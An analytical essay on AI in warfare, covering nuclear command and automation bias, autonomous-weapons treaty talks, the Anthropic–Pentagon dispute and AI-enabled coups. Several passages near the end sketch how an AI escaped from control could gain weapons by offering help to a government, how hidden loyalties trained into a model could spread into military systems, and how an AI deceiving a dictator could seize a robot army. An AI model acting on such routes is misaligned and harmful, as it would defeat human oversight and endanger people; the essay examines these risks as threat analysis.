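People disagree about whether AI would make a crisis more dangerous. Kimball thinks AI-enabled warfare will leave people less time for judgement, and that leaders under stress will trust a machine's analysis over their own, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green agree about automation bias but argue that automation, if used properly, can make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time.

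Both can be right about time, because they partly discuss different situations. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and faster software doesn't change that. If checking a warning takes ten minutes and sending an order takes five, the leader has at most fifteen minutes to think. Software that cuts the checking to four minutes gives the leader six more. In a fight between drones and air defences, by contrast, the pace depends on how fast the enemy decides. Each side that speeds up forces the other to do the same, and people soon can't follow. A fast conventional battle could then escalate into a nuclear crisis before any leader understands how it began.

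Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that simple rule-based automation had been part of nuclear operations for decades. They thought modern machine learning was too easy to fool for such work, and that cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to adopt it early. Seven years later, Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to build AI into nuclear command and control.

AI might also threaten second strikes by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on for retaliation. The attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once. If a country has ten launchers and an attacker destroys each with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is

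1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent

Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker runs a risk of almost 10 per cent that at least one survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others. An attacker who had broken into the whole fleet's communications could do much better. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that the defender has countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

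Fear of losing the ability to launch a second strike can be dangerous even if Fearon is right. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could make states quick to fire in a crisis, and Horowitz and colleagues expect the most frightened governments to accept the riskiest kinds of automation. A machine side could benefit without defeating anyone's submarines if governments believed a rival could do so and responded by handing more of the launch process to software.

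### The rules for guns and drones

Armies have much weaker reasons to keep a person in charge of a small drone than of a weapon that could destroy a city. A drone that chooses its own target also keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. By December 2025, the UN talks had agreed only provisionally on how to define an autonomous weapon (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Whoever switches on such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

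It isn't clear how many autonomous weapons are already in use. Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while activists quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say some drones have struck independently in a few conflicts. They may disagree partly because they define "autonomous" differently. If a pilot picks a tank on a screen and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone, one observer might call it autonomous and another might not.

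The three largest military powers have different positions:

- The United States opposes a binding treaty and prefers non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft under its plan. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons.
- Russia also opposes binding rules. It calls human control an important constraint, but rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define it clearly.
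- China has said it supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons, which among other things nobody could stop once they had started. A drone with a working off-switch would escape such a ban. In a white paper of November 2025, China called for human control of all relevant weapons systems.

American opposition to rules on autonomous weapons has grown. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists Russia, Belarus and North Korea as opponents of a 2024 UN resolution on these weapons, with China and Israel abstaining. In October 2026, when 163 states backed a call to negotiate rules, the United States and Israel joined those three in voting against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). North Korea announced an AI-enabled torpedo system a few weeks later. The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions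 on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons* reports that Israel has used robotic dogs in Gaza, and that a US start-up says it is in talks to supply Israel with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for work in tunnels, possibly including combat.

The best chance in years of a treaty on autonomous weapons came in November 2026, at the Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, adopted in 1980, already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules, and about 100 supported such rules. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. On the first day, Russia held up the agenda with a demand, supported by no other state, about when observers could speak. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*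 (2026), citing the Guardian, says Russian objections defeated the push for a binding treaty early on 21 November, after an all-night session.

The members instead told a group of government experts to develop an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such an agreement would need Russia's consent under this convention. Supporters could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Governments banned anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs by negotiating outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined those bans.

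The number of usable weapons a treaty left for a machine side to take over would depend on the details of the rule. Many remote-controlled drones already have a camera, a computer and software that follows a target, so the operator's approval may be just one message to the computer. If a law only forbids soldiers to skip that message, the drones can still fire without it once someone changes the software. Requiring a separate physical circuit for approval, which the drone's computer couldn't alter, would protect people better, but it would also make the drones vulnerable to jamming again, a weakness armies want to remove.

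### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, clashed over the same question. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person.

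In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department, which it said included similar limits.

Anthropic's stand shows that a supplier can refuse to let an army use its model in this way, though with serious consequences for the supplier. One supplier's refusal also achieves little when others are available. The government has a reasonable objection too, since few people would want a private company to decide how an elected government may defend the country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that limits on military AI should come from the law rather than from unilateral decisions by the Pentagon or Silicon Valley. A law would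 apply to every supplier, though not to foreign armies.

### How rivalry arms the machines

Suppose two rival armies each decide whether to keep human approval for their drones' attacks. An army that removes it alone gains 3, because its drones are faster, and its rival loses 3. Every army that removes it also costs both sides 2, through accidents and the risk that the machines stop obeying anyone. The first number in each cell is for army A:

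| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A removes approval** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each army does better by no longer requiring human approval to fire, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm machines that act on their own, though neither wanted to, and each ends up with a payoff of −4 instead of 0.

If each removal lowered both sides' payoffs by 3.5 instead of 2, an army would always do worse by removing approval. It would get −0.5 instead of 0 against a cautious rival, and −7 instead of −6.5 against a reckless one. Governments would then only have to believe that the danger from the machines was greater than the military advantage, and wouldn't have to trust each other. Good evidence of that danger could therefore do more to keep approval in place than a treaty that nobody can verify, although a government that is losing a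 war may ignore it.

Rival states can also arm machines much faster than a machine could arm itself. An AI that had escaped human control would have to earn money, rent servers and hide every purchase, while Ukraine's army orders ground robots by the thousand and pays people to maintain them.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race between states to build superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Only the third is new, and they think states are likely to underestimate it because it sounds like science fiction. They expect governments to want AIs that serve national power rather than humanity, so the systems that end up with weapons may be those their makers chose for their skill in gaining power.

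Rendall and colleagues also quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its own code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. The AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent. A government about to lose a war might accept help from a human-level AI and give it access to drones in return. The AI would then get weapons openly, from a government that believed it was an ally.

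### Whether this is really a race

Two countries are in an arms race when each would buy fewer weapons if the other did, so buying similar weapons at the same time is not enough. Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race over drones and jammers, since each side's new equipment is plainly a response to the other's.

It is much less clear that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. American leaders often talk as if there is a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI, and Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and much of Chinese policy since 2025 has aimed to spread existing AI through industry and public services. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), the United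 States rejected global governance of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026, while China called for limits and close cooperation. China's words may be partly tactical, because a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader.

Companies would also keep building stronger AI without a foreign rival, because customers pay for it. If that is right, a Chinese halt would slow American progress less than the word "race" suggests.

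The case for calling it a race is stronger for armed machines. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as competing to make decisions faster, and that competition could continue even if no company sold chatbots. But even here, there is little public evidence of what each would do if the others stopped.

A mistaken belief in an arms race can start a real one. In Richardson's equations, each side reacts to the other's arms, but a government can react just as strongly to arms it only imagines. If China sees the United States rushing to arm machines against a Chinese programme that barely exists, it has a good reason to build one. The country that is ahead has more freedom to avoid this than the one behind. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of everyone else in AI. If he is right, it could take time to test its systems before arming them and still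 be ahead.

### Robot armies that obey a few people

A ruler with no foreign enemy may still want robot soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group seize power, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

People have stopped such attempts before by refusing orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work, though. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders cleared the city.

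If a coup needs twenty commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all obey is only 12 per cent. A ruler can replace those who refuse, as the Chinese leaders did, but that takes time and warns others. With robots that run the same software, the coup depends on one decision instead of twenty.

Davidson and colleagues worry about open loyalty, where robots obey a head of state or a company's leaders, and about hidden loyalty, where someone who helps train an AI secretly makes it serve them. If that AI later helps build its successors, the hidden loyalty could spread into military systems that the person never worked on. Horowitz and colleagues thought a regime that feared a coup might similarly be tempted to automate its nuclear forces, so that a few trusted people could control them without the rest of the army.

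A dictator's loyal robot army would leave humans vulnerable in a war with machines, because it would have replaced the soldiers who might have noticed a strange order and ignored it. An AI that deceived the dictator or changed the robots' software would gain control of the whole army at once.

Davidson and colleagues recommend designing military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, checking it for hidden loyalties, and sharing control among more people. Refusal is the hardest of these to get right. A robot that obeys every order is useful to a tyrant, but one that can refuse must judge for itself which orders are lawful, and it may judge wrongly or be open to persuasion. Human armies partly solve the same problem through numbers, since a thousand soldiers won't all make the same mistake about an order, while a thousand copies of one program might. An army could restore some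 of that variety by buying its robots' software from several developers, but the robots would then work together less well.
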